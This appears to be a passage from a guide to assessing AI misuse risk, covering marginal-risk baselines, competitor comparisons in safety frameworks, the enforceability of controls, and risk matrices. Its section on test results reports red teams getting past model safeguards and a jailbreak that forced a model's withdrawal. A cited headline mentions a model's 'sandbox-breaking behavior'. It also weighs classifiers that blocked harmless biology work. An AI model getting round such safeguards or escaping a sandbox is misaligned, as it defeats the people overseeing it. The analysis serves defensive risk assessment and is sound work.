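In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. It rose further with a hypothetical system that could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks. With the 2025 AI, the expected loss increased most for phishing by amateurs. No single factor explained the increases across the models, and the number of attempts per actor was never the main factor. In the simulated experts' responses, the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure still limited how often criminals would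 attack.

In the models of the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, 2025 AI reduced the estimated harm. The simulated experts suggested that clumsy AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the reduction came from the team's formula for the mean of a quantity, which is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. If the best guess is 2 attacks and the range is 1 to 15, the mean is 4. If the simulated expert narrows the range to 1 to 3, the mean falls to 2, even though the best guess is still 2 attacks.

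The simulated experts were also more cautious than the human ones in the one model that both covered. Their probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Overall, the humans expected much larger increases in harm, more than ten times larger in some comparisons. The other eight models may therefore understate the effect of AI.

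The human experts disagreed much more about the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and the other quantities have no upper limit. Still, it suggests that developers put most of their testing into the factor experts already disagree about least.

The team assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates. The team also left out entirely new kinds of attack and did not model rare disasters separately, which lowers the estimates. Current AI systems are far more capable than those of late 2025, so the figures for a system that solves every task are probably the better guide today.

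Murray and colleagues advise against using their models' exact numbers for decisions. The models are more useful for finding where experts disagree. A small company can get some of that benefit by listing three factors, with a range for each and a sentence explaining where the range came from.

### Marginal risk

The nine models compare attacks using AI with attacks in a world without it. The difference is marginal risk, which is the risk with a tool released minus the risk in a stated baseline without it. If the writing assistant contributes to 60 invoice frauds a year, but the gangs would have succeeded in 45 of them with emails they wrote themselves, the assistant adds 15 frauds. An expert in the severity study asked which deaths to count under a flawed kidney formula. Marginal risk includes only the deaths that would not have happened without the formula.

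*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends stating increases in risk as absolute figures, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Percentages also fail when nobody has yet committed the crime, because any percentage increase from zero would be infinite. A developer can still give the absolute change, such as "from none to about two a year".

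NIST's guidelines for dual-use models cover only marginal risk, the additional or novel risk a model introduces. This makes sense because no decision about the writing assistant could prevent the 45 frauds that would happen without it. But developers also use marginal risk in a more ambitious argument.

### "The same help is already available"

The argument from availability concludes that a release is acceptable because the tool adds little to what people can already do. It has four steps:

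1. People who want to do harm can already get the same help elsewhere.
2. If the developer withheld this tool, they would use that other help instead.
3. So the release would cause little extra harm.
4. A release that causes little extra harm is acceptable.

A new tool sometimes adds little risk because similar tools already exist. If ten free photo-location tools are already as accurate and easy to use as a new one, the new one probably won't help many more stalkers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. If such a model only offers what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, it adds minimal risk.

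But developers often lack the evidence for the first step. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found too little evidence to establish how much open models added to the risk from existing technology. Two and a half years later, the open-weight framework reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with the alternatives.

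Kapoor and colleagues also propose a procedure for filling the gap, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out in six steps. Applied to the photo tool, the developer would:

- describe the threat, here a violent man looking for his former partner;
- estimate how often such men already find women without the tool;
- list existing defences, such as confidential addresses and court orders;
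- test how much the tool adds;
- consider how hard it would be to defend against the addition;
- state the assumptions and uncertainties.

The third item on this list is easy to forget. A court can order a public office to keep a woman's address secret, but the order doesn't affect a picture her friend has posted.

### Available help may be hard to use

Skilled enthusiasts can already work out where many photographs were taken. Suppose they could locate 40 per cent of the developer's test pictures and the tool could locate 31 per cent. If the developer compared only these scores, it would conclude that the tool adds nothing.

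But an enthusiast may spend a whole evening on one picture. Suppose only two of the twenty violent men have the skill and patience, and each tries once a year. With the same 40 per cent chance of finding the house and going there, they would cause 2 × 1 × 0.40 × 0.40 cases a year, or about one every three years. With the tool, all twenty can try twice a year, causing about five cases a year. Although the tool is less accurate than the existing method, it adds more than four and a half cases a year because more men can try, and each can try more often.

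Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examine the argument when the alternative is another company's AI model with weaker safeguards. They argue that, even if the two models are equally capable, a company could weaken its own safeguards without adding to misuse only if criminals know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. They doubt that the first two conditions always hold and think the third is unlikely to. People may stay with a famous model because they have not heard of the more dangerous one or lack the computing power to run it. Models with different strengths can also do more harm together than either could alone.

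The argument is weaker still for accidents. If two chatbots give bad medical advice, a sick person who uses only the second is no safer because the first was already available. Such harm grows with the number of people who use either one.

A downloadable model may also become more dangerous after release, when users remove its safeguards or train it further. The open-weight framework therefore warns that a comparison made on the day of release cannot establish how much harm will follow. It reserves the most intensive evaluation for models that surpass the best closed ones. But a model less capable than the best closed ones can still be the first at its level of capability that anyone can download and alter.

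### When the baseline moves

Even if the estimates are correct, judging each release by how much it adds to current misuse can allow a large total increase, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose criminals commit 100 frauds a year with existing tools, and each developer may release a new tool if it adds no more than 10 per cent to the current total. Ten releases that each add the full 10 per cent allowed would raise the total to 100 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 259 frauds a year.

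*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Alaga and Chen, compares two baselines for measuring the risk a new model adds. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises when a more dangerous one is released. Alaga and Chen warn that under a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. They found that developers are inconsistent about stating which baseline they use.

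*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) says that justifying each open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one is a "slippery slope". Developers cannot take back downloaded weights, so each release permanently raises the baseline.

Marginal risk can also shrink as total risk grows. A comment under *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the extreme case of three AI developers, each independently 80 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe. With two developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.2², or 96 per cent. With three, it is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. The third developer can correctly say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, although it would be intolerably dangerous by itself.

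### Can one tool answer for the total?

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that it is unfair to hold one developer responsible for the combined harm of everyone's tools. If a company withheld its photo tool, reporters would lose it, but stalkers would still use other tools to find women. Williams and colleagues criticise comparisons with competitors, but they agree that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure and easier to estimate than absolute risk.

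A small example shows what is right about this reply. Suppose stalkers would find 10 women a year from photographs with no AI tool, 40 with either tool A or tool B alone, and 45 with both. Together, the two tools account for 35 extra cases a year.

| Method of counting | Tool A, released first | Tool B, released second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each with no AI tools | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Compare each with the tools already released | 30 | 5 | 35 |
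| Average over both possible orders of release | 17.5 | 17.5 | 35 |

If both developers use the pre-AI baseline, their figures sum to 60 cases, which is 25 too many. If they use the post-AI baseline, the sum is correct, but B looks harmless only because it was released second. The last row gives each tool's Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total fairly, which Murray and colleagues use instead to divide the increase in harm among the four factors. Shapley values are equal for identical tools and add up to the correct total, but developers will rarely have the figures to calculate them.

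An AI developer may argue that a harm would have happened without its model because other developers offer similar ones. Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five companies' mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can argue that the worker would have died even without exposure at its mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable. It is reasonable to treat AI developers similarly.

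For the decision about tool B alone, though, the useful figure is 5, the number of cases its developer could prevent by holding it back while A remains available. The figure of 30 is how many cases B would add if A's developer withdrew A or made it safe. A register should contain both figures, because the first alone gives nobody a reason to fix either tool and the second alone overstates how many cases a single developer can prevent.

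### The baselines developers use

Some developers compare a new model with unaided people, with the technology of an earlier year or with their own previous model. Ziosi and colleagues mention a similar rule in European transport, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the existing ones. The total danger does not rise under that rule when a new train replaces an old one, as it usually does. But a new AI tool is usually added to those already in use, so the total danger can rise even if the new tool is as safe as the others.

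Comparison with competitors is less common. Williams and colleagues found that, of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks published by October 2025, at least six referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Developer | Comparison in its framework, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent ones; would then urge the US government to act |
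| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, but would announce this and remain stricter than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind | Might lower security if public models with weaker security had similar capabilities |
| Meta | Puts a model in its highest risk class only if the threat would not occur without that particular model |
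| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools and information, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Meta's test is the most permissive of these if read literally. If two equally capable models could each help a terrorist in the same way, removing either one would not prevent the threat, so neither would reach the highest class. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft's approach for making its risk assessment depend on other companies' tolerance for risk.

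OpenAI's conditions are stricter. It would have to confirm rigorously that the other model was dangerous and judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. But a company has trouble measuring even its own model's capabilities, and competitors may keep their safeguards secret. Williams and colleagues found no framework that explained how the developer would make these comparisons. They also warn of a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets the standard for the others.

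Developers often revise their risk frameworks. *Silent Revision* (2026) records that one company changed its response to a "high" risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A register that uses another company's framework as its standard should therefore name the version.

The baseline needs a date for the same reason. The photo tool's entry might read, "Adds about 4.6 stalking cases a year compared with a world without AI photo-location tools, and about 1 compared with the tools available on 1 December 2026." If a competitor later withdraws its tool, the developer will know the second figure is out of date.

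## Controls and whether they can be enforced

The stalking row in the photo tool's register relies on one control. When a photo shows a residential street, the tool gives ordinary users only the name of the town. This control will cut stalking cases from five a year to one only if determined men cannot get round it.

### Design, guards and information

ISO/IEC Guide 51 gives designers an order of preference for reducing risk. They should start with inherently safe design, which removes or reduces a hazard, then add guards and protective devices if some of the hazard remains. They should rely on information for use, such as warnings and instructions, only for the danger left after both steps. For example, a lawnmower company could replace the steel blade with nylon line, fit a handle that stops the line spinning when the user lets go, and print a warning on the casing.

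Even a warning does some good for someone mowing a lawn, because he wants to avoid injury. It is useless against a stalker, who wants the harm to happen, and a guard has to withstand his attempts to defeat it. The order of preference among controls therefore matters even more for deliberate misuse than for accidents.

| Step | Control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Leaving out training data | The photo tool's developer removes pictures of residential streets before training |
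| Guard | Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline requests to find a named person's home |
| Guard | Input and output filters | A separate program replaces a residential street with the name of the town |
| Guard | Identity checks and vetted access | Only verified newsrooms get exact results |
| Guard | Monitoring and account removal | Staff close an account that has uploaded fifty pictures of one woman |
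| Information | Watermarks | An image generator hides a mark in its pictures so that software can recognise them |
| Information | Licence terms | A clause forbids stalking |
| Information | User warnings | A notice says that the location may be wrong |

Some of these placements are debatable. Refusal training is a guard, even though it changes the model itself as safe design does, because the model keeps the ability and is only trained to refuse requests to use it. Monitoring is a guard only if somebody responds to what it finds. Ziosi and colleagues point out that it mainly supports detection and escalation, and that any reduction in risk comes from the human review, restriction or withdrawal that follows. A watermark can help a social network recognise a fake advertisement if the network checks for it, but it does not stop anyone from making one.

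Information can also help people other than the user. For example, refuge residents who learn which pictures not to post have strong reason to follow the advice.

A team that needs ideas for controls can consult *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), which collects 831 measures from 13 documents. It sorts 98 per cent of them into 23 types under four headings: governance and oversight, technical and security, operational process, and transparency and accountability. About 30 per cent come under governance and oversight, which includes board structures and protection for whistleblowers. Those measures may lead a company to make better decisions, but a register row needs a control that would interrupt the scenario, and a board committee would not stop a stalker from finding an address.

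### Five questions about a control

An assessor can judge a control's enforceability by asking five questions:

1. Does the control bind someone who ignores the rules?
2. Can the developer detect a breach?
3. Can the developer act on a breach?
4. Does the control survive if someone copies or modifies the tool?
5. What test shows that it works?

A control is enforceable if it restricts people who ignore the rules, in every form of the tool they can get, and a test supports this. It is partly enforceable if it restricts only some of those people, or only while the developer runs the tool. It is declaratory if it works only on people willing to comply. The table applies the questions to four possible controls for the photo tool.

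| | Leaving out training pictures | Output filter | Newsroom accounts | Clause against stalking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binds rule-breakers | Yes | Yes, unless he finds a gap | Yes, unless he borrows an account | No |
| Breach detectable | Not if someone retrains a copy | Yes, if staff read the logs | Sometimes, from unusual searches | Rarely |
| Developer can act | Not on a copy | Yes: repair the filter, close the account | Yes: suspend the account | Yes, once it knows who he is |
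| Survives copying or modification | Copying, yes; modification, unless someone adds the missing pictures | No | No | The words survive but still bind nobody |
| Test | Try 200 residential pictures, before and after specialists retrain the model | Pay outsiders to obtain exact residential locations | Send applications from invented newsrooms | None that involves stalkers |
| Rating | Enforceable, if the test confirms it | Partly enforceable | Partly enforceable | Declaratory |

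Leaving out the pictures scores poorly on detection and response but still gets the best rating, because it doesn't depend on anyone catching offenders. Suppose the original tool placed 62 of 200 residential pictures within 200 metres and the new version places 6. If nothing else changes, the expected number of cases falls from 5 a year to 5 × 6/62, or about one every two years. But the new version would also fail to locate a reporter's picture of a bombed block of flats, and the company may decide that it cannot sell it.

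Many small companies build on a model that someone else trained, so they cannot choose its training data. They can still make their products safer by leaving out functions. For example, a photo tool that gives every user at most the name of a town does not need newsroom accounts.

Developers can fudge the test more easily than any other part of the answer. NIST wants them to have evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it, and describes how to get it from a red team, a group that plays the attacker. The team should be independent, have an incentive to succeed, and know at least as much about the system as a real attacker would. If it has less time, money or skill than the attacker, the developer should compensate by giving it extra access or an easier task. For the photo tool, two engineers trying to defeat their own filter over a lunch hour would be a poor test, because a real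 attacker may be a man who has been thinking about one woman for a year.

### What the tests have found

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review from August 2026, covers five practices that developers use against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and cyberattacks. Developers can change the model itself by filtering its training data and adjusting its behaviour after training. Monitoring and access control apply to its use. The fifth practice, testing before release, informs both the decision to release and the design of the safeguards. The five do not include licence terms or user warnings.

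Filtering the training data seems to be the longest-lasting control. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues left text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, totaling 300 million tokens (fragments of words). That was more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added later could withstand. The filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities.

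These models were small by current standards. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a filtered model can also still use dangerous information that a user supplies. Researchers do not know precisely which texts produce which abilities, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments with training data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

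*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) compares the effort needed to alter each kind of control, because governments could use the same techniques for censorship. Changing the training data takes very large computing resources and access to the whole training process, while someone who runs the system can easily change a run-time filter. A developer can therefore repair a filter that lets harmful content through in days, but anyone who gets a copy of the system can disable the filter just as quickly.

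The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares two models released six months apart. Specialists needed about 10 minutes to find a general way past the older model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the newer model's. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) suggests how to turn such times into estimates of risk. The developer uses the red team's effort to estimate how long an attacker would need, then estimates how many attackers would persist that long. Suppose all twenty violent men in the photo tool's estimate would spend 10 minutes getting round a filter, but only four would spend seven hours. A filter that took seven hours to get round instead of 10 minutes would then cut the expected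 number of cases from five a year to one. But if one of the four published his method, the other sixteen might need only 10 minutes.

### Repeated attempts and layers of controls

An attacker's success rate on a single attempt can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025) noted that skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of only about 7 per cent per attempt would produce that result, because the chance of ten failures in a row would be 0.93¹⁰, or roughly a half.

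The most capable models have had similar trouble. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* records that when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said testing had found no universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that defeat the safeguards on almost any subject. Soon afterwards, a technique for getting past the safeguards prompted the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a program that flags risky requests, which blocked that technique in over 99 per cent of cases. This figure does not show how the classifier would perform against a technique that nobody had yet reported, because it covers only one that Anthropic already knew about.

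Even a filter that blocks 99 per cent of attempts depends heavily on other controls. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the account after three blocked attempts, the chance falls to 3 per cent, but if the same person can open ten accounts, it rises to 26 per cent. The filter, account monitoring and identity checks may each look modest alone, but each makes the others more effective.

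Developers call layered controls defence in depth. The usual mistake is to multiply the failure rates of controls that fail together. Suppose the photo tool has two controls that each stop 80 per cent of stalkers. If the controls fail independently, 4 per cent of stalkers get past both. If everyone who gets past one also gets past the other, for example with a borrowed newsroom account, 20 per cent do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of leading AI companies, separates controls that detect and block bad requests from controls on who can use a model. Combining the two makes sense because they can fail for different reasons. The Forum notes that some developers have begun to use tests of safeguards to estimate the remaining risk, accounting for how the controls work together.

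A filter that checks messages one at a time can also miss a harm that builds slowly. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. His conversations with ChatGPT included harmful advice and 1,275 mentions of suicide, spread over months and many chats. They observe that developers mostly evaluate controls on short exchanges, although some of the most severe harms develop gradually.

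Most of the evidence on monitoring comes from cases that companies have chosen to publish. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* discusses a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described several attempts to use its models for worrying biological research. In each case, the company disrupted the activity, strengthened its defences, and told the authorities and other companies where appropriate. These cases show that Anthropic can detect and act on some breaches, but not what share of all attempts it detects. NIST suggests measuring that share by having a red team misuse the service and counting how often monitoring detects it.

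### Terms that nobody enforces

Nearly every AI service has a usage policy that forbids uses such as fraud and stalking. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Kevin Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers and found little public information about how the developers enforced them. Without that information, a register's author has no grounds for assuming that a similar clause is enforced.

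Such a clause still helps honest people understand the limits, and it gives the company a clear reason to close an account without a long dispute. The register should list the monitoring and account closures as the control, with a figure for how many offenders they reach. Enforcement also depends on whether a platform is willing to act, not only on whether it can. In the audit by Qiwei and colleagues, X took images down after copyright complaints but not after reports of non-consensual nudity.

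Companies' promises about their own conduct can also be statements of intent that outsiders cannot check. The Future of Life Institute (2025) criticised Anthropic's deployment standard for models that need stricter safeguards because it required threat modelling, red-teaming, monitoring and rapid repairs only as high-level outcomes, without measurable protocols. Almost any monitoring would satisfy a promise to "monitor for misuse", but an outsider could check a promise to have staff review flagged accounts within 24 hours and to publish the monthly figures.

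### What experts thought in 2024

Before there was much test evidence, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on how effective they expected 27 measures to be against four kinds of risk. The table covers two of those risks and shows how many experts agreed that a measure would be effective against each.

| Measure | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Disruption of critical sectors |
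|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 91% | 91% |
| Independent audits before release | 87% | 79% |
| Input and output filters | 84% | 68% |
| Selecting training data | 71% | 51% |
| Identity checks on customers | 70% | 62% |
| Training models to be harmless | 46% | 37% |

At least 91 per cent of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. The low rating for harmlessness training fits later evidence that specialists can bypass it. The experts were less impressed by selecting training data, but this method has since done well in tests.

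The survey provides little evidence about enforceability, because Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it. A developer cannot take these conditions for granted. Incident reporting, the experts' favourite measure, does not prevent harm unless somebody acts on the reports, and Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response. Only 8 per cent of the experts worked in industry, so few had experience of operating these controls.

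### Published weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer see how people use the model, block a request, close an account or make anyone install a fix. The open-weight framework acknowledges that identity checks, filters and control over deployment all depend on an interface between the user and the model, which publication removes. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its own models. Z.AI has an interest in publication continuing, which makes the admission more persuasive.

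For the photo tool, the output filter and the newsroom accounts would both go from being partly enforceable to providing no control. The estimate would return to the inherent rate of 5 cases per 50,000 users. If 200,000 people used the downloaded version in the same way, the developer should expect 20 cases a year and would probably hear of none.

Some controls travel with the weights. Refusal training is one, but a small amount of further training can remove it, and even people with harmless aims can weaken it by accident when they adapt a model. Unlearning, which tries to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model, has similar problems. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such fragile measures can give a developer unjustified confidence and lead to a release that the evidence does not support. Users can also remove watermarks. Only leaving dangerous material out of the training data holds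 up reasonably well, though it has the limits described above.

Even if few people have the skill to remove safeguards, one skilled team can publish an altered version for everyone else to download, according to the framework. The largest models have some protection because they need expensive computers, which for now concentrates the risk among people with money and expertise, but a photo tool that runs on a laptop lacks this protection.

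Small specialist models often have no safeguards to remove. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 per cent (about 11) had any safeguards. Of the highest-performing tools, 23 per cent had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open-source.

After publication, other organisations operate the remaining controls. Websites that host models can refuse to carry altered versions, and cloud companies can act on misuse they discover. A bank can check the name on an account before it pays a fraudulent invoice. The register should name the organisation that operates each of these controls, and should rely on a control only if that organisation has agreed to operate it or already does. The register should also have a row for harms from flaws in the model itself, since the developer can issue a corrected version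 but cannot make anyone adopt it.

Publishing weights may still be justified. A refuge could run a downloaded photo tool on its own computer and check a resident's pictures without sending them to a company. Security staff can adapt a published model to their own systems, and outside researchers can examine it far more closely than a hosted one. The developer has to weigh these benefits against the risk, estimated without the controls it will lose on publication. It can also release the model in stages. With GLM-5.3, vetted security partners tested the model first, a hosted service followed, and the full weights came last.

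### When legitimate users need the dangerous function

A tool that finds security flaws is hard to control because its legitimate users need its most dangerous ability, so a developer who removed that ability would have no product to sell.

A filter has trouble telling legitimate requests from malicious ones, because a hospital's security engineer and a ransomware gang can send exactly the same request about the same program, and either can say the work is authorised. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that a model infers the context from text supplied by the user, who may be lying. Refusal training therefore cannot settle the ambiguous cases. The paper proposes checking who the user is before granting access.

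Anthropic has built its product range around this idea. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model, both released on 9 November 2026. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes.

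According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Fable's classifiers block high-risk security tasks, such as penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) and writing code that exploits a flaw. They also block most biology research tasks. Older models answer the blocked requests instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

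Developers can also restrict the task more than the person. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan who have not joined the cybersecurity programme can still use Mythos inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs. They get help finding and fixing flaws without access to the unrestricted model. This approach suits other dual-use tools as well. The photo tool's developer could let anyone ask whether a picture matches the town in its caption, which is what a fact-checker usually needs, without offering to find the street.

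Vetted access appears to have substantial benefits. Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic first shared an earlier Mythos model, began in April 2026 with about 50 partners and later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. TechSpot noted that users had reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems by the time Mythos 5 came out in June. In a test on 1,829 known flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent, while Opus 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, found 81.3 per cent with its safeguards turned off. Opus therefore also needs good safeguards, because restricting the strongest model does little if the next one is almost as useful to a criminal.

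On the five questions, vetted access is partly enforceable. It works against outsiders who ignore the rules, because they have no account. Anthropic runs the model, so it can look for breaches and withdraw access, but the control would fail if someone stole the weights. The control is weakest inside the approved organisations. Suppose 200 organisations each give access to 50 employees, and each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing the account or losing it to a thief. There would be one breach a year on average, and ten if Anthropic approved ten times as many organisations. A useful test would measure how many false applications get through and how quickly Anthropic notices a stolen account. Customers and regulators would learn much more from those results than from the length of the application form.

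### What controls cost legitimate users

If misuse is rare, even an accurate filter blocks more honest requests than harmful ones. Suppose the writing assistant gets a million requests a day, of which 100 come from fraudsters. Its filter catches 95 per cent of the fraudulent requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the honest ones. Each day it blocks 95 fraudulent requests and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one block in a hundred is correct.

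Anthropic expected Claude Fable 5's safeguards to interrupt fewer than 5 per cent of sessions overall, but at launch they blocked almost all biology questions. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported that harmless requests triggered them and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Mistakes are hard to avoid in biology because legitimate research can involve dangerous material. Developing a live vaccine means growing the organism that causes the disease, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

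In August, Anthropic rewrote its classifier's rules and cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent. With Fable 5.2, it recorded about 40 per cent fewer biology blocks and 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1. If nothing else changed between the two cuts, 100 biology blocks at launch would have become 15 in August and 9 in November.

Anthropic says that the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. If so, most of the requests the classifier no longer blocks are harmless, and blocking them burdened earlier users while adding very little safety. But a drop in the number of blocks cannot establish this, because the number would also drop if the classifier missed more dangerous requests. For each filter, a register should give both the share of harmful requests it lets through and the share of honest requests it stops. The photo tool's developer could estimate the second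 share by running 500 pictures from real news stories through the filter and counting how many lose their exact location.

The response to a suspicious request also affects how much harm a false alarm does to a legitimate user. If a student's request is wrongly flagged, passing it to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, gives her a slightly worse answer, refusing it gives her no answer, and closing her account could make her lose a term's work. Harsh responses therefore need stronger evidence than mild ones. NIST suggests scanning with cheap automated methods and having a person check what they flag, which can protect users' privacy and reduce mistakes.

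Monitoring still reduces privacy somewhat, even for people the filter never blocks. Forrester reports that Anthropic made 30-day retention mandatory for all traffic to its two new models. A law firm or a clinic may be unable to accept that, even if its staff are honest.

Vetted access is hardest to get for people without a well-known employer. A volunteer who maintains a free program used by thousands of companies, for example, may have no company to name on the application form. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced wider access to Mythos 5 and a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. The fund may help some of these people.

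The photo tool's control has such a gap. A refuge worker checking whether a picture reveals a resident's street is not a journalist, so the filter shows her only the town. She may conclude that the picture is safe to post. The developer could verify refuges as well as newsrooms, but some violent men would then pose as refuge staff.

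## From ratings to a release decision

The photo tool's stalking row now has an estimate of five cases a year before controls and one after them, with injuries ranging from a broken wrist to death. To decide whether to release the tool, the developer has to combine likelihood and severity, then compare the result with a rule about how much risk is acceptable.

### Four ways to state one estimate

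Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies may state a risk as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format, and the *Safety & Security Chapter* accepts words as well as numbers. The stalking row after controls could take any of these forms:

| Format | Entry |
|---|---|
| Matrix | Likelihood "high", severity "extreme": a red cell |
| Multiplied score | 4 × 5 = 20 out of 25 |
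| Range | 0.15 to 6.7 cases a year, best guess 1 |
| Probability distribution | 50% chance that the true rate is above 1 case a year, 27% above 2, 8% above 5; one case in ten ends in death |

The last two entries use the uncertainty factor of 6.7 calculated earlier for this tool. They assume that the true rate has a 90% chance of lying within the range and that the control stops exactly 80% of cases.

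The range extends much further above the best guess of one case a year than below it, so the average over the whole distribution is nearly two. Suppose the developer has promised not to release the tool if it would lead to more than two cases a year. The best guess is well below that limit, the average is just below it, and the top of the range is above it. The limit is therefore incomplete until the developer says which figure it applies to.

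### What goes wrong in a matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a colour, usually from green to red, and many organisations also number the bands and multiply the two numbers. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox published a mathematical critique of the method.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 9% (band 3: 1–10%) | 11% (band 4: 10–50%) |
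| Loss | $90 million (band 5: $10–100 million) | $2 million (band 4: $1–10 million) |
| Score | 3 × 5 = 15 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Expected loss | $8.1 million | $220,000 |

B gets the higher score, although A's expected loss is about 37 times as large. The two likelihoods are almost equal and the two losses differ by a factor of 45, but the score counts each difference as one step because each pair falls in adjacent bands.

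Multiplying band numbers can also put harms in the wrong order. If each band covers values ten times as large as the band below, every step up multiplies the expected loss by about ten. But a step from band 1 to band 2 doubles the score, while a step from 4 to 5 raises it by only a quarter. A harm in likelihood band 1 and severity band 5 scores 5, and one in likelihood band 2 and severity band 3 scores 6, though the first typically has ten times the expected loss. Adding the band numbers would order that pair correctly but would still rate A and B as equal, with 8 each.

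Cox also showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, often less than a tenth. One cell can hold very different risks. The cell for likelihood band 3 and severity band 4, for example, covers everything from a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million to a 10 per cent chance of losing $10 million, whose expected loss is a hundred times larger.

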